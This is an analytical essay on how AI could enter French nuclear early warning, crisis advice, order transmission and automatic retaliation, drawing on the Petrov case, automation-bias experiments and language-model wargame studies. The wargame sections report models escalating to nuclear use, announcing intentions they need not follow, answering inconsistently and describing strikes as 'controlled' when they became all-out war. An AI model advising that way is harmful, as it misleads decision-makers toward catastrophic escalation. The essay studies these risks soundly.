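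Faster warning could also make launch on warning possible for a state that could not manage it before. A state that needs 20 minutes to recognise an attack and 15 to order and carry out a launch can't fire before a missile with a 30-minute flight lands. If AI cut recognition to ten minutes, the state could launch in time. Its leader would then have a new and dangerous option, and a deadline for using it. The United States keeps the option to launch while under attack, and Russia's published policy lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

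Hautecouverture observed that people worried about AI in early warning have begun to argue for no-first-use policies, under which a state promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a promise would do little to prevent a launch caused by a false alarm, because the leader ordering it would believe that the other side had already fired.

France has so far lacked the sensors to launch on warning independently, and its submarines make doing so unnecessary. JEWEL might supply the sensors, but nothing in French doctrine suggests that a president would want to use them to launch on warning. France's existing policy is to wait for certainty, so it could use all the time gained from faster warning to think.

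Chiva testified to parliament that France's competitors and adversaries already used better information processing to make early warning more precise, and that this did not challenge the foundations of French deterrence. Fayet quotes him as adding that France should keep watching such innovation, with 2050 or 2060 in mind.

Chiva's conclusion is reasonable but incomplete. An adversary who learns a few minutes earlier that French missiles are coming still has to stop them, and the extra time alone does little to help. But France could also suffer if a foreign warning system failed. If Russian software mistook a natural event for a French or American attack, the credibility of the French deterrent would give Russian leaders a reason to believe the alarm. Such software might also misread a French nuclear warning strike, since it would never have processed one before.

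### Scarce examples, false inputs and the Petrov case

The French doctrine centre, quoted by Fayet, estimates that preparing data takes 70 to 80% of the time needed to design a neural network, the type of program behind most recent AI. For missile warning, the United States has a large archive of infrared recordings from decades of tests and space launches, and from the many ballistic missiles fired in recent wars. But engineers lack examples of a real nuclear attack and recordings of the unusual conditions that might look like one. Europe would start with even less data, since it has never operated warning satellites beyond the demonstration stage. Its engineers would need American recordings, simulations, or several years of their own observations.

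Simulations can fill part of the gap, but engineers can simulate only what they have thought of. A deep-learning system may still give a confident answer when the input is unfamiliar. Saltini warns that such a system could mistake harmless signals for missiles or miss real ones, and that officers would struggle to find out why. Engineers can build models that are easier to inspect, but she says these perform somewhat worse.

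An adversary could also tamper with the inputs. SIPRI's *The role of space systems in nuclear deterrence* (2023) lists electronic interference and cyber operations among the threats to satellites that nuclear-armed states use for early warning. If the system uses machine learning, an attacker can also search for small changes to the data that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Few states would gain from faking a nuclear attack and drawing retaliation on themselves or on everyone. They have better reasons to hide a real launch, or to cause so many false alarms that officers stop believing the system.

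The most famous false alarm occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre near Moscow. The computers reported that an American missile was on its way, then four more, and rated the alert as highly reliable. Neither machine learning nor an attacker was involved. Relations with the United States were very tense, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

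Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He put the odds that he was right at about even. No missiles arrived. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had lined up with a satellite's sensors.

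The Petrov case shows that a warning system can report an attack with high confidence when there is none, and that a person can catch the error by using knowledge the system lacks. Petrov used what he knew about how the United States would be likely to fight a nuclear war to judge an alert from satellite software that only measured light.

Petrov's report was one step in a longer process, so the incident does not prove that he alone prevented a nuclear war. Had he passed the alert on as genuine, senior officers would still have looked for radar confirmation, and the Soviet leadership would have had to order a launch. The incident also does not prove that people reliably catch false alarms. Petrov had trained as an engineer, and he believed that colleagues with a more conventional military background might have reported an attack. Automation bias could make a modern officer even less sceptical,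 especially after years of correct alerts.

The 1983 Soviet false alarm provides little evidence about whether AI would have done better or worse. The Soviet computers followed rules that engineers had written. A classifier trained on many recordings of sunlight on clouds might have dismissed the signal at once, but it might have made the same mistake if none of the recordings had included that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

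Extra minutes help most when independent evidence can arrive during them, as in Petrov's wait for the radars. An AI system that alerted leaders sooner, on satellite data alone, would give them more time but less evidence at the start. They would lose nothing if they then waited for the radars, but the faster system would make them less safe if the early alert led them to decide before radar evidence was available.

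### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are extremely rare. In a hypothetical example, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000.

Over 100 million days, there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Of the roughly 10,099 alarms, only 99 would be real, so an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack. This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

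chance of attack given an alarm = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

If a second sensor of the same quality, such as a radar, made errors independently of the first, about 98 of the 100 attacks would trigger both sensors. Both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days (1 in 10,000 multiplied by 1 in 10,000). When both reported an attack, the chance that it was real would rise to about 99%.

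Finally, suppose that a shared fault causes both sensors to give a false alarm on 1 day in 100,000. That adds 1,000 joint false alarms over the same period, and the chance that a joint alarm reflects a real attack falls to about 9%.

| Assumed case, over 100 million days | Attacks reported | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors that agree | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
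| Two sensors that agree but can share a fault | 98 | 1,001 | About 9% |

The shared fault in this example is ten times rarer than a single sensor's false alarms, but it removes almost all the benefit of adding a second sensor. The pair is no more convincing than one sensor with a tenth of the original false-alarm rate. For a joint alarm to be more likely real than false, shared faults would have to be rarer than attacks, occurring in this example on less than about one day in 2,700 years. That rate is too low to establish by running the system and counting its errors.

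The result also depends heavily on the assumed chance of an attack before the alarm. If leaders in a severe crisis put it at 1 in 1,000 for that day, an alarm from the same single sensor would mean about a 91% chance of attack. They might be right to take the alarm more seriously. But a false alarm would also be most convincing when tensions were highest, and leaders who overestimated the adversary's hostility would overestimate the chance that the alarm was real. The sensor's error rate might also rise, because adversaries are most likely to jam satellites, move missiles and fire conventional weapons during a crisis.

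AI that fuses satellite and radar data can introduce an error that affects both readings, even if the sensors share no fault. In the simplest arrangement, separate programs analyse the satellite's infrared signal and the radar signal, and officers compare the results, so the radar may contradict a mistaken satellite reading. In a fused system, one model receives both feeds and produces a single estimate. During training, it may have learned that a radar track nearly always follows a strong infrared signal. When sunlight then produces a false infrared signal, the model may interpret faint radar clutter as the expected track. Officers would see what looked like confirmation from two sensors, even though the radar result depended on the infrared one.

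A shared fault can enter in other ways. Engineers might use the same flawed simulations to train the parts that process each feed, or install one faulty update across the whole system. If officers see only the final estimate, they may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

Fusion can also reduce errors. A model that accounted for how the sensors fail could classify a bright infrared signal without a radar track as more likely to be sunlight than a missile. But it would need good data on how often both sensors fail together, and such failures are too rare to provide many examples. Saltini considers AI most beneficial in narrow tasks with redundancy and human oversight built in. A classifier that cleans up only the infrared signal fits that description better than a model that combines all the sensor data, provided that the radar analysis stays separate.

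The United States has already experienced a fault of this general kind, without modern AI. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered the live American warning system. Screens at several command centres showed a large missile attack, but they all drew on the same false data, so their agreement did not confirm an attack. Officers resolved the alarm by checking directly with the satellite and radar operators, none of whom had detected any missiles, but fighters had already taken off.

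JEWEL will need the same kind of independent check. If a French and a German infrared satellite watched the same region, Europe would still have coverage if either one broke down, but sunlight on the same clouds might cause false alarms in both. Their agreement would therefore be weaker evidence of an attack than agreement between a satellite and a radar. A common interface that passed on only a combined alert would hide which sensors had agreed.

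## AI advice to the person who decides

An error in a combined alert can reach the president unnoticed, and more errors can enter when staff turn the information into advice. A decision-support system can influence each step of this work and determine how fast everyone does it, even though it gives no orders.

### An invented crisis briefing

Suppose NATO has been fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state for six days. At 2.10 a.m. the French president joins a secure call to consider ordering a nuclear warning. Since midnight, 640 intelligence reports have come in. A language model has condensed them into two pages, and a second program has scored the possible responses.

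The summary draws on 41 of the 640 reports. It states that the adversary has moved mobile nuclear missile launchers out of two bases and that its leader has gone into a bunker. It omits a report from a single human source, who said that the crews moved the launchers because they feared the allies would bomb the bases next. The president can ask for the source of anything in the summary but has no way to know that this report is missing. An officer who had read every report could point out the omission, but the staff are using the software because nobody has had time to read them all.

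A president might receive a briefing in which a language model estimates a 70% chance that the adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. Meteorologists can check a 70% forecast of rain against thousands of earlier forecasts, but the president cannot check how reliable this estimate is, because no war between nuclear-armed alliances has ever reached this point. The model will give reasons if asked, but they may not describe the calculation behind the estimate. Saltini points out that such models contain billions or even trillions of parameters, and that apart from some limited aspects nobody can trace how an input becomes an output. Human analysts can't fully explain their hunches either, but the president may have worked with an analyst for years and know when that person tends to exaggerate.

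The second program compares the nuclear warning with waiting and contacting the adversary. It scores each option out of ten on its likely effect on the adversary and on how well it avoids escalation. The warning gets 8 and 2, and contact gets 4 and 7. If effect counts for 60%, the warning comes first, by 5.6 to 5.2. If the two criteria count equally, contact comes first, by 5.5 to 5.0. Somebody chose the weights months ago for an exercise, and the president sees only the ranking. The staff could display the weights, but the scores would still be guesses about how a foreign leader will react. The ranking also omits any option that nobody entered, such as a private assurance that the allies will not attack the launchers.

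A clock on the same screen shows 18 minutes, the program's estimate of how soon the adversary could fire. This estimate is based on the assumption that the adversary is preparing to fire, which the president is still trying to confirm. The French submarines could retaliate the next day, and any admiral on the call could say so. That makes the deadline easier to challenge than the rest of the briefing, if somebody thinks to do it.

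If the president now orders the strike, a human has made the decision, but the omission of one report has raised the estimate, given weight to the warning and started the countdown. The president may see three separate reasons to act when all three result from the same omission, much as two sensors with a shared fault can seem to confirm each other. Human staff also leave things out, but analysts who have read different reports can contradict each other in front of the president, which is less likely if they all start from the same summary.

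### What French command doctrine expects

French doctrine for conventional command describes a similar arrangement, with ranked options and a commander in the loop. The texts Fayet reviewed place the commander at the decision points of an otherwise automated process. The defence ministry's AI task force wanted decision support at the tactical, operational and strategic levels, before, during and after a mission. Staff would test their plans in simulations against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous moves. French planners expect "targeted automation" of decision-making to shorten the decision cycle by 2040.

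French planners also list principles that technology must leave intact: a human remains at the heart of the decision, and command stays undivided and continuous. These principles protect the commander's authority but do not settle who chooses the decision points. In the invented briefing, the president chooses the response after software has already selected the facts, the estimate and the ranking without a commander present.

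The doctrine's warning about trusting algorithms that have often been right applies here. An officer who checks a program's answers a hundred times and finds one mistake will understandably check less often. That may be tolerable in logistics, where people can soon spot and correct mistakes. In a nuclear crisis, trust in the software would have to come from its record on other tasks. A president who had watched it predict artillery movements correctly for a week might also trust its estimate of the enemy leader's intentions, a different task with hardly any past cases.

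The doctrine also warns that faster decisions could lead to a runaway command process. It calls on users to keep criticising the machine's proposals, but it values AI partly because AI can find correlations that human analysts cannot. A commander can hardly retrace such a correlation. In a crisis, the most anyone could do is ask whether independent evidence supports it, which takes time that AI is meant to save.

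### Arcadia

France is now building software of this kind, a command system called Arcadia that uses AI to help staff follow and direct a battle. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the army staff, described Arcadia as France's response to the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). Maven combines large amounts of battlefield data with AI analysis to help commanders identify targets and decide more quickly. NATO personnel began training on Maven in August 2025, which Justel said raised questions of digital sovereignty.

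The French army developed the Arcadia system with Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, building on Artemis, a data-processing project that the ministry began in 2022. The army tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and France, and then took it to a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. The army also has a language model for staff officers, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness* that Arcadia will include a "kill web", a network connecting sensors with weapons. Lausson (2026) reported in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* that journalists saw Arcadia at a presentation on 29 September 2026 and that it will not enter service before the end of 2027.

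Nobody has publicly documented a link between Arcadia and the French nuclear forces. Justel presented it as a battlefield system, and France plans to offer it to European partners, which would be unlikely if the software were built into the national nuclear chain. An indirect influence on the president is more plausible. In a conventional war that led to a nuclear warning, the president would learn about the fighting from conventional commanders. If they relied on Arcadia, the facts it selected could reach the president through an ordinary military briefing. This is an inference from what the system does, and no French official has described such a use.

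Britain is working on a similar system and discussing how to connect it to Maven, Justel said. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) write that the use of AI in US nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to its use in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. In all three countries, then, the software is arriving first in the conventional staffs that would brief a leader before any nuclear decision.

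### Experiments on people who take a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, reports an experiment on automation bias in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France and Britain, judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system, and they could change their answers.

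People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the adviser was said to be. A head of state who has used a chatbot and seen a few demonstrations might well belong to the group most prone to automation bias.

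The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and each aircraft had a correct identification. A president would have specialists present and would be afraid of making a mistake, which might encourage more checking. But the president would be judging an intention and could not check the answer afterwards.

Later work suggests that professional skill and training in AI protect only partly against bad AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a course on using AI, six cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for one group, which scored about 73% on average, against 85% for doctors who received correct advice. The trial had no group working without AI,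 so it measures the harm done by bad advice but not the overall value of the tool.

Saltini notes that decision-makers may trust AI too little as well as too much, and that either error can distort a decision even when the software works correctly. In the invented briefing, a president who had just seen the program make a trivial mistake might ignore its correct report that the launchers were returning to base.

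### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, act as leaders of invented nations. The models responded to one another over a simulated 14-day crisis by choosing from 27 actions, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five escalated at first, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. One model justified its move towards nuclear war by writing that it just wanted peace in the world. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and that nuclear strikes were rare outliers.

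Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026) used newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in the 21 crisis games of *AI Arms and Influence*. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and simulated accidents occasionally made a chosen action more severe.

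The 95% figure that de Roucy-Rochegonde cited counts the games in which at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. King's College London's summary, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), also gives 95% for games in which both sides made nuclear threats or raised their alert levels, so the two results are easy to confuse. Individual models used nuclear weapons less often than the 95% figure suggests. The table counts each model's 14 appearances, 12 against rivals and two when it played both sides of a game.

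| Model | Nuclear alerts or threats | Tactical nuclear use or beyond | Threat of a strategic strike or beyond | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini reached all-out war once, by deliberate choice. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the accident rule escalated a slightly less extreme action the model had chosen. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

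In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won, but in games with a deadline it used them every time and won 75% of the games. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the time limit from that of other features of those scenarios. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions.

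The game's rules probably account for part of the escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The models saw the outcome of every earlier turn, so a model that escalated may simply have been playing well. Payne uses territory to represent strategic advantage in general, but in a real crisis the more aggressive side may gain no advantage, and any lead it had would be worthless after a nuclear exchange.

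*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to an adviser's work. In it, eight models recommended actions to real states, including France. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers put every question to every model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

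In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, which it did in 58% of its answers.

Part of the gap between Payne's 95% and this 1.9% arises because the first counts games and the second counts moves. An average game in Payne's study lasted about 16 turns, with two players moving each turn. If each move carried an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of such games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap could come from the rules, the deadlines, the choice of models, or the way one side's escalation provokes the other's.

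The benchmark's more worrying result for an adviser is that the models answered inconsistently. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times and changed only the order of the options, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. The advice also varied by country, with seven of the eight models recommending nuclear options most often to North Korea. This may be a reasonable response to North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data, and the benchmark's design makes it impossible to tell which.

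Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. They cite another study, based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. A French staff could not assume that tests in English would predict a model's advice in French, and it would have particular reason to check how the model describes Russian intentions.

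### From a game to a president's adviser

A game between models does not include the person the adviser is supposed to help. A president could reject a bad recommendation, demand another option or telephone the adversary. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. He told Axios, for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that people already use them in decision support, where the models shape the discussion among human strategists. His win rates and count of nuclear strikes are therefore very weak evidence of how often a president with such an adviser would use nuclear weapons.

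The models' errors of judgement are more relevant to advice, because an adviser also has to predict the adversary. In open-ended games, Claude forecast its opponents well, missing by an average of 85 points on a scale where all-out war counts as 1,000. In one game with a deadline, it was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. A president who had received good forecasts for ten turns would have had good reason to trust the eleventh, which is the kind of trust French doctrine warns about.

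The wording of AI advice also matters. When GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes in one game, it described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule turned them into all-out war on the same turn. A staff officer who copied that description into a briefing would make the option sound safer than it was, even if the briefing's facts were all correct.

The benchmark has different limits. It asks for one choice from a fixed list, which Jensen and colleagues do not recommend as a way to use the models, and it has no correct answers, so a model that recommends nuclear threats more often is not necessarily giving worse advice. But a sound adviser should not change a recommendation because somebody repeated the question or reordered the options. The results are a good reason not to rely on a single answer from any of the eight models, though developers have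 since released newer ones that might do better.

### The case for AI advice

Human advice is flawed too. A president woken at two in the morning may fix on the first explanation, and frightened advisers may hesitate to contradict it. Advisers also choose what to leave out, usually without recording the choice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* says that language models are attractive for such work because they can absorb more material than people can, process it faster and generate ideas without human emotion. Fayet reports that French researchers expect combining people and machines to make command systems safer and more reliable in many cases, but do not expect full automation to replace human responsibility.

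The best use of a language model might be to look for evidence against the prevailing view. In the invented briefing, an officer could ask it to search all 640 reports for innocent explanations of the launchers' movements. It would probably find the report that the summary omitted, and an officer could read the original in a minute. This requires much less trust, because people check the result against a document instead of accepting a probability. If the search found nothing, however, they might conclude too quickly that no such evidence existed. The search would also miss any evidence that nobody had collected. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons.

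The claim that software helps because it lacks emotion is weaker. Fear can cause haste, but it can also cause caution, and it helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. Payne suggests that human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may rest partly on horror, and that models without it discussed nuclear strikes mainly as useful tools. An adviser that removed panic but made a nuclear strike sound like a routine option would not obviously be an improvement.

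### Evidence that could settle the question

The danger depends on how many mistakes the software makes and how many of them people catch, so neither side can settle the argument by counting mistakes alone. Suppose that 10 in 100 briefings written by humans contain a serious error and the president's staff miss 40% of those errors, so four flawed briefings get through. If AI cuts the number of flawed briefings to five but sounds so convincing that the staff miss 80% of them, four still get through and safety has not improved.

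A useful experiment would put serving officers, diplomats and former ministers through simulated crises, randomly assigning some groups to ordinary human briefings and others to briefings prepared with AI. The organisers would plant false reports in some briefings and omit important facts from others. These errors would need to follow long runs of correct advice, and the participants would need to be tired and working against a deadline. The organisers would record how often each group reached a false conclusion, how long it deliberated, and whether it used any time saved to seek other evidence. If the groups with AI made fewer serious errors overall, including in the sessions where the software was wrong, the case for using it would be strong. If they worked faster but missed more of the planted errors, the sceptics would be right about the most important risk.

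The armed forces could collect some of this evidence already. In exercises with Arcadia, they could record how often commanders reject the top-ranked option and whether they were right. Assessments of an adversary's intentions are harder to test in exercises, because the organisers invent those intentions. Old crises would make better tests, because archives sometimes show what the other side really planned. But a language model may have been trained on accounts of how the crisis ended, so researchers would need records that had never been public.

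## Carrying out the order, and automatic retaliation

A president's decision has no effect until a crew receives it and accepts it as genuine. Rocha calls this problem the "always/never" dilemma, a term from American research. The weapons must always be usable when the president orders their use, and never usable otherwise. The two aims conflict because an extra code can stop a rogue officer, but can also go missing in a war and block a valid order.

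### From the president to the crew

The president would probably give the order from Jupiter, the command post under the Élysée palace. Rocha expects the president to consult the defence council, the president's personal military chief of staff and the chief of the defence staff first. The order then goes to the chief of the defence staff, who is responsible under a 1996 decree for having it carried out. This officer works through a nuclear operations centre and is the only military commander who takes part in both preparing and executing the nuclear plans.

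The government control described earlier runs alongside this chain under the prime minister and involves two checks. The armed forces minister must ensure that an order can be given at any time, but only by a legitimate authority. The chief of the defence staff must ensure that the forces carry out the order as the plans prescribe. The chief also passes on the order, so the two chains overlap at the top. Every step, from the president's decision to the firing of the missiles, requires codes that authenticate the order.

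The order travels over RETIAIRE, a network reserved for nuclear deterrence. RETIAIRE relies partly on RAMSES, a hardened network in service since 1988 that also carries conventional military traffic. French authorities try to keep nuclear and conventional communications apart, but Rocha warns that an attack on RAMSES in a conventional war could look like an attempt to cut off the nuclear forces. If both networks failed, the staff could use SYDEREC, a last-resort system with its own antennas and tethered balloons at sites around France. The state has been preparing ANUBIS, the successor to RAMSES, since 2022.

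The navy sends messages to the submarines from transmission centres at Rosnay, Sainte-Assise and La Régine, with a secondary station at Kerlouan. Orders to the air force go through Taverny and Lyon-Mont-Verdun. Colonel Raphaël Venot of the strategic air forces said at a November 2024 conference that the president could also reach a submarine through the air force's transmitters, and the aircraft through the navy's. His remarks appear in the conference proceedings, *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (CEA – Fondation Charles de Gaulle, 2025).

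Venot also said that a crew receiving the order in flight would have to decide alone whether the message was intact and met the rules, whether they were allowed to act on it, and exactly what they were being ordered to do. They train to leave no room for doubt. They also train to fly the whole mission without GPS, using maps and the aircraft's own instruments, so that they do not depend on any outside system.

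Captain Jérôme Colonna d'Istria, who commanded a missile submarine until 2021, said that a submarine commander must stay hidden and still be able to receive the president's order at any time. The commander has to keep checking the boat's position, its freedom to manoeuvre, its equipment and the alertness of more than 110 people during a patrol of over 70 days. The conference speakers did not explain how the crew would check the order or which actions would then release the missiles.

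The names of the networks and the general division of responsibility are public, but the form of the codes, how the president carries or obtains them, and the instructions to a crew that loses contact with Paris are secret. Bruno Tertrais of the FRS advised the makers of *Jupiter*, a film about a French president considering nuclear use against Russia. He described the real procedure as totally confidential in RTL's *La procédure est totalement confidentielle* (2026).

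### What AI could do for the networks, and what it would expose

At the same conference, an audience member asked how the deterrence programme draws on civilian innovation, including AI. François-Xavier Dufer, the armaments engineer who oversees deterrence at the procurement directorate, replied that he sometimes told colleagues in the forces they would need "a little more AI" to make full use of future systems. He expected the number of possibilities to grow so quickly that people would need assistance to respond in time. He added that engineers and the forces would have to convince themselves they were not playing the sorcerer's apprentice, and that this was not easy in deterrence.

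Dufer's answer qualifies Hautecouverture's later testimony that weapons engineers have an almost visceral distrust of autonomous technology, since a senior engineer can distrust autonomy and still want software to assist people. Dufer did not say which systems he had in mind, so his answer is not evidence that France uses or plans to use AI in its order networks.

AI has plausible uses in the RAMSES transmission network. If an attack destroyed part of the network, software could find a route through the surviving links faster than an operator working from a diagram. It could compare a transmitter's temperature and power consumption with past readings and warn engineers before a part failed. It could also search network traffic for signs of an intruder. None of these programs would need to read the order or hold the codes. As long as the codes remained secure, an attacker who took over the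 routing software could delay or block an order but not forge one.

Delay could still be serious, and the software would give an attacker new targets. A routing program needs an up-to-date map of the network, which an enemy planning to destroy the network would want. An intrusion detector has to learn what normal traffic looks like. CEA – Fondation Charles de Gaulle records that the strategic air forces carry out about 70 nuclear operations or exercises a year, which might supply examples, but a real order could arrive through jamming and damaged links, when no traffic looked normal. A detector that can block suspicious messages might then block the order.

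Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the detector alert operators but not block traffic. They could also keep such software out of SYDEREC, so that its faults would not affect both the main network and the backup.

### If the president dies first

An enemy might try to prevent retaliation by killing the people who can order it or cutting their communications. Strategists call this decapitation. Rocha distinguishes between states whose political leader keeps control of the decision in peace and war, and states whose leader delegates it to military commanders. Delegation makes decapitation harder but increases the risk that someone will use the weapons without authorization. Rocha places France in the first group, though he notes that some foreign scholars consider it an example of delegation.

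He also argues that concentrating authority in the president guarantees that someone is always in command. That holds only if a successor can take over quickly. Under Article 7 of the French constitution, the president of the Senate takes over provisionally if the presidency falls vacant, and the government does so if the Senate president is also unable to serve. Alain Poher took over twice as Senate president, after Charles de Gaulle resigned in 1969 and after Georges Pompidou died in 1974. But the Senate is less than three kilometres from the Élysée, and a single nuclear weapon on central Paris could kill the president, the Senate president and most of the government.

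The constitution does not explain how a surviving minister would prove to a submarine crew that nuclear authority had passed to that minister. France may well have secret arrangements for this, such as a designated successor kept away from Paris or a second set of codes. The submarines could wait for days while the survivors established who was in charge. Succession keeps the decision with a living person who can learn who attacked and whether the war is continuing. It fails if no successor survives or if none can contact the submarines.

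Britain also has letters of last resort, which each new prime minister writes by hand to the commanders of the four Trident submarines. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and the navy destroys it unopened when the prime minister leaves office. A commander would open it only after concluding that an attack had destroyed the British state and killed the prime minister and any designated deputy. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, but published accounts list four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under an ally's command.

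The letters make it pointless to kill the prime minister in order to prevent retaliation, since the attacker cannot know what they say. But the prime minister may have written them years earlier, without knowing who would attack or why. The commander also has to work out whether Britain has been destroyed or the submarine's radio has failed, and might have no way to learn that the survivors had agreed a ceasefire.

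France might not be able to copy this arrangement. By public accounts, a British crew can fire without a code from shore, while Rocha describes codes at every step of the French chain. A letter to a French crew would be useless without the codes, and storing the codes on board would make unauthorised use easier. No public source shows that French submarines carry such letters.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

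The Soviet answer was the Perimeter system, which Western writers nicknamed the "Dead Hand". The Belgian defence researcher Alain De Neve (2025), in *Guerre, paix et algorithmes*, dates it to 1985 and describes two main parts. One was a rocket with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. As it flew over the country, it would broadcast a recorded launch order to any surviving missile silos and command posts. The other was a control system designed to detect the effects of a nuclear attack, including blast pressure, radiation, ground tremors and silence on military radio channels.

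The dispute is over whether a person had to act before the rocket took off. De Neve first describes a control system that could launch intercontinental missiles by itself unless it detected a human signal to stop. He later writes that most sources agree a human operator had to activate Perimeter, and that its nickname does not prove the whole process was automatic. Both descriptions could be true if Soviet leaders switched the system on during a crisis and it carried out the remaining steps automatically.

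Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter, gave a different account of it to Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, a 2009 article in *Wired*. He said a senior official had to switch the system on. If its sensors then indicated nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the general staff were dead, the system automatically transferred launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who decided whether to launch.

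The rocket and its purpose are therefore well established, but the last step remains uncertain. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but no public evidence establishes how it works today or whether it includes machine learning. The Emergency Rocket Communications System, the American counterpart that De Neve describes, also had a transmitter on a missile, but it relayed orders from the national leadership. Much like SYDEREC, it provided another way to send a human order, so it is not evidence that the United States automated the decision.

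| Answer to decapitation | Who decides to retaliate | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | A surviving political leader | No successor survives, or crews cannot confirm who it is |
| Sealed letters | A dead prime minister, through a commander who judges that the conditions are met | The commander mistakes lost contact for the end of the state |
| Switched on in a crisis, with duty officers | A few officers who know little beyond what the sensors report | The officers trust a false reading |
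| Switched on in a crisis, then fully automatic | Nobody, after the leader turns it on | A false reading starts a nuclear war |

### The argument for automatic retaliation

The case for a fully automatic system can be set out as follows.

1. A nuclear attack is less likely if the attacker expects retaliation.
2. A surprise attack could kill everyone able to order retaliation, or cut them off from the forces.
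3. An enemy who believed it could do this would have less to fear from striking first.
4. A machine that recognised the attack and sent the order itself would remove that hope.
5. No safer arrangement would remove it as well.
6. The machine would prevent more nuclear wars than it caused.

If all six statements are true, a state should build the machine. Few people would dispute that the prospect of retaliation deters, but it does not follow that retaliation must be certain. An enemy that thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing its largest cities would have a very strong reason not to attack, and hidden submarines with living crews probably already create a greater risk than that.

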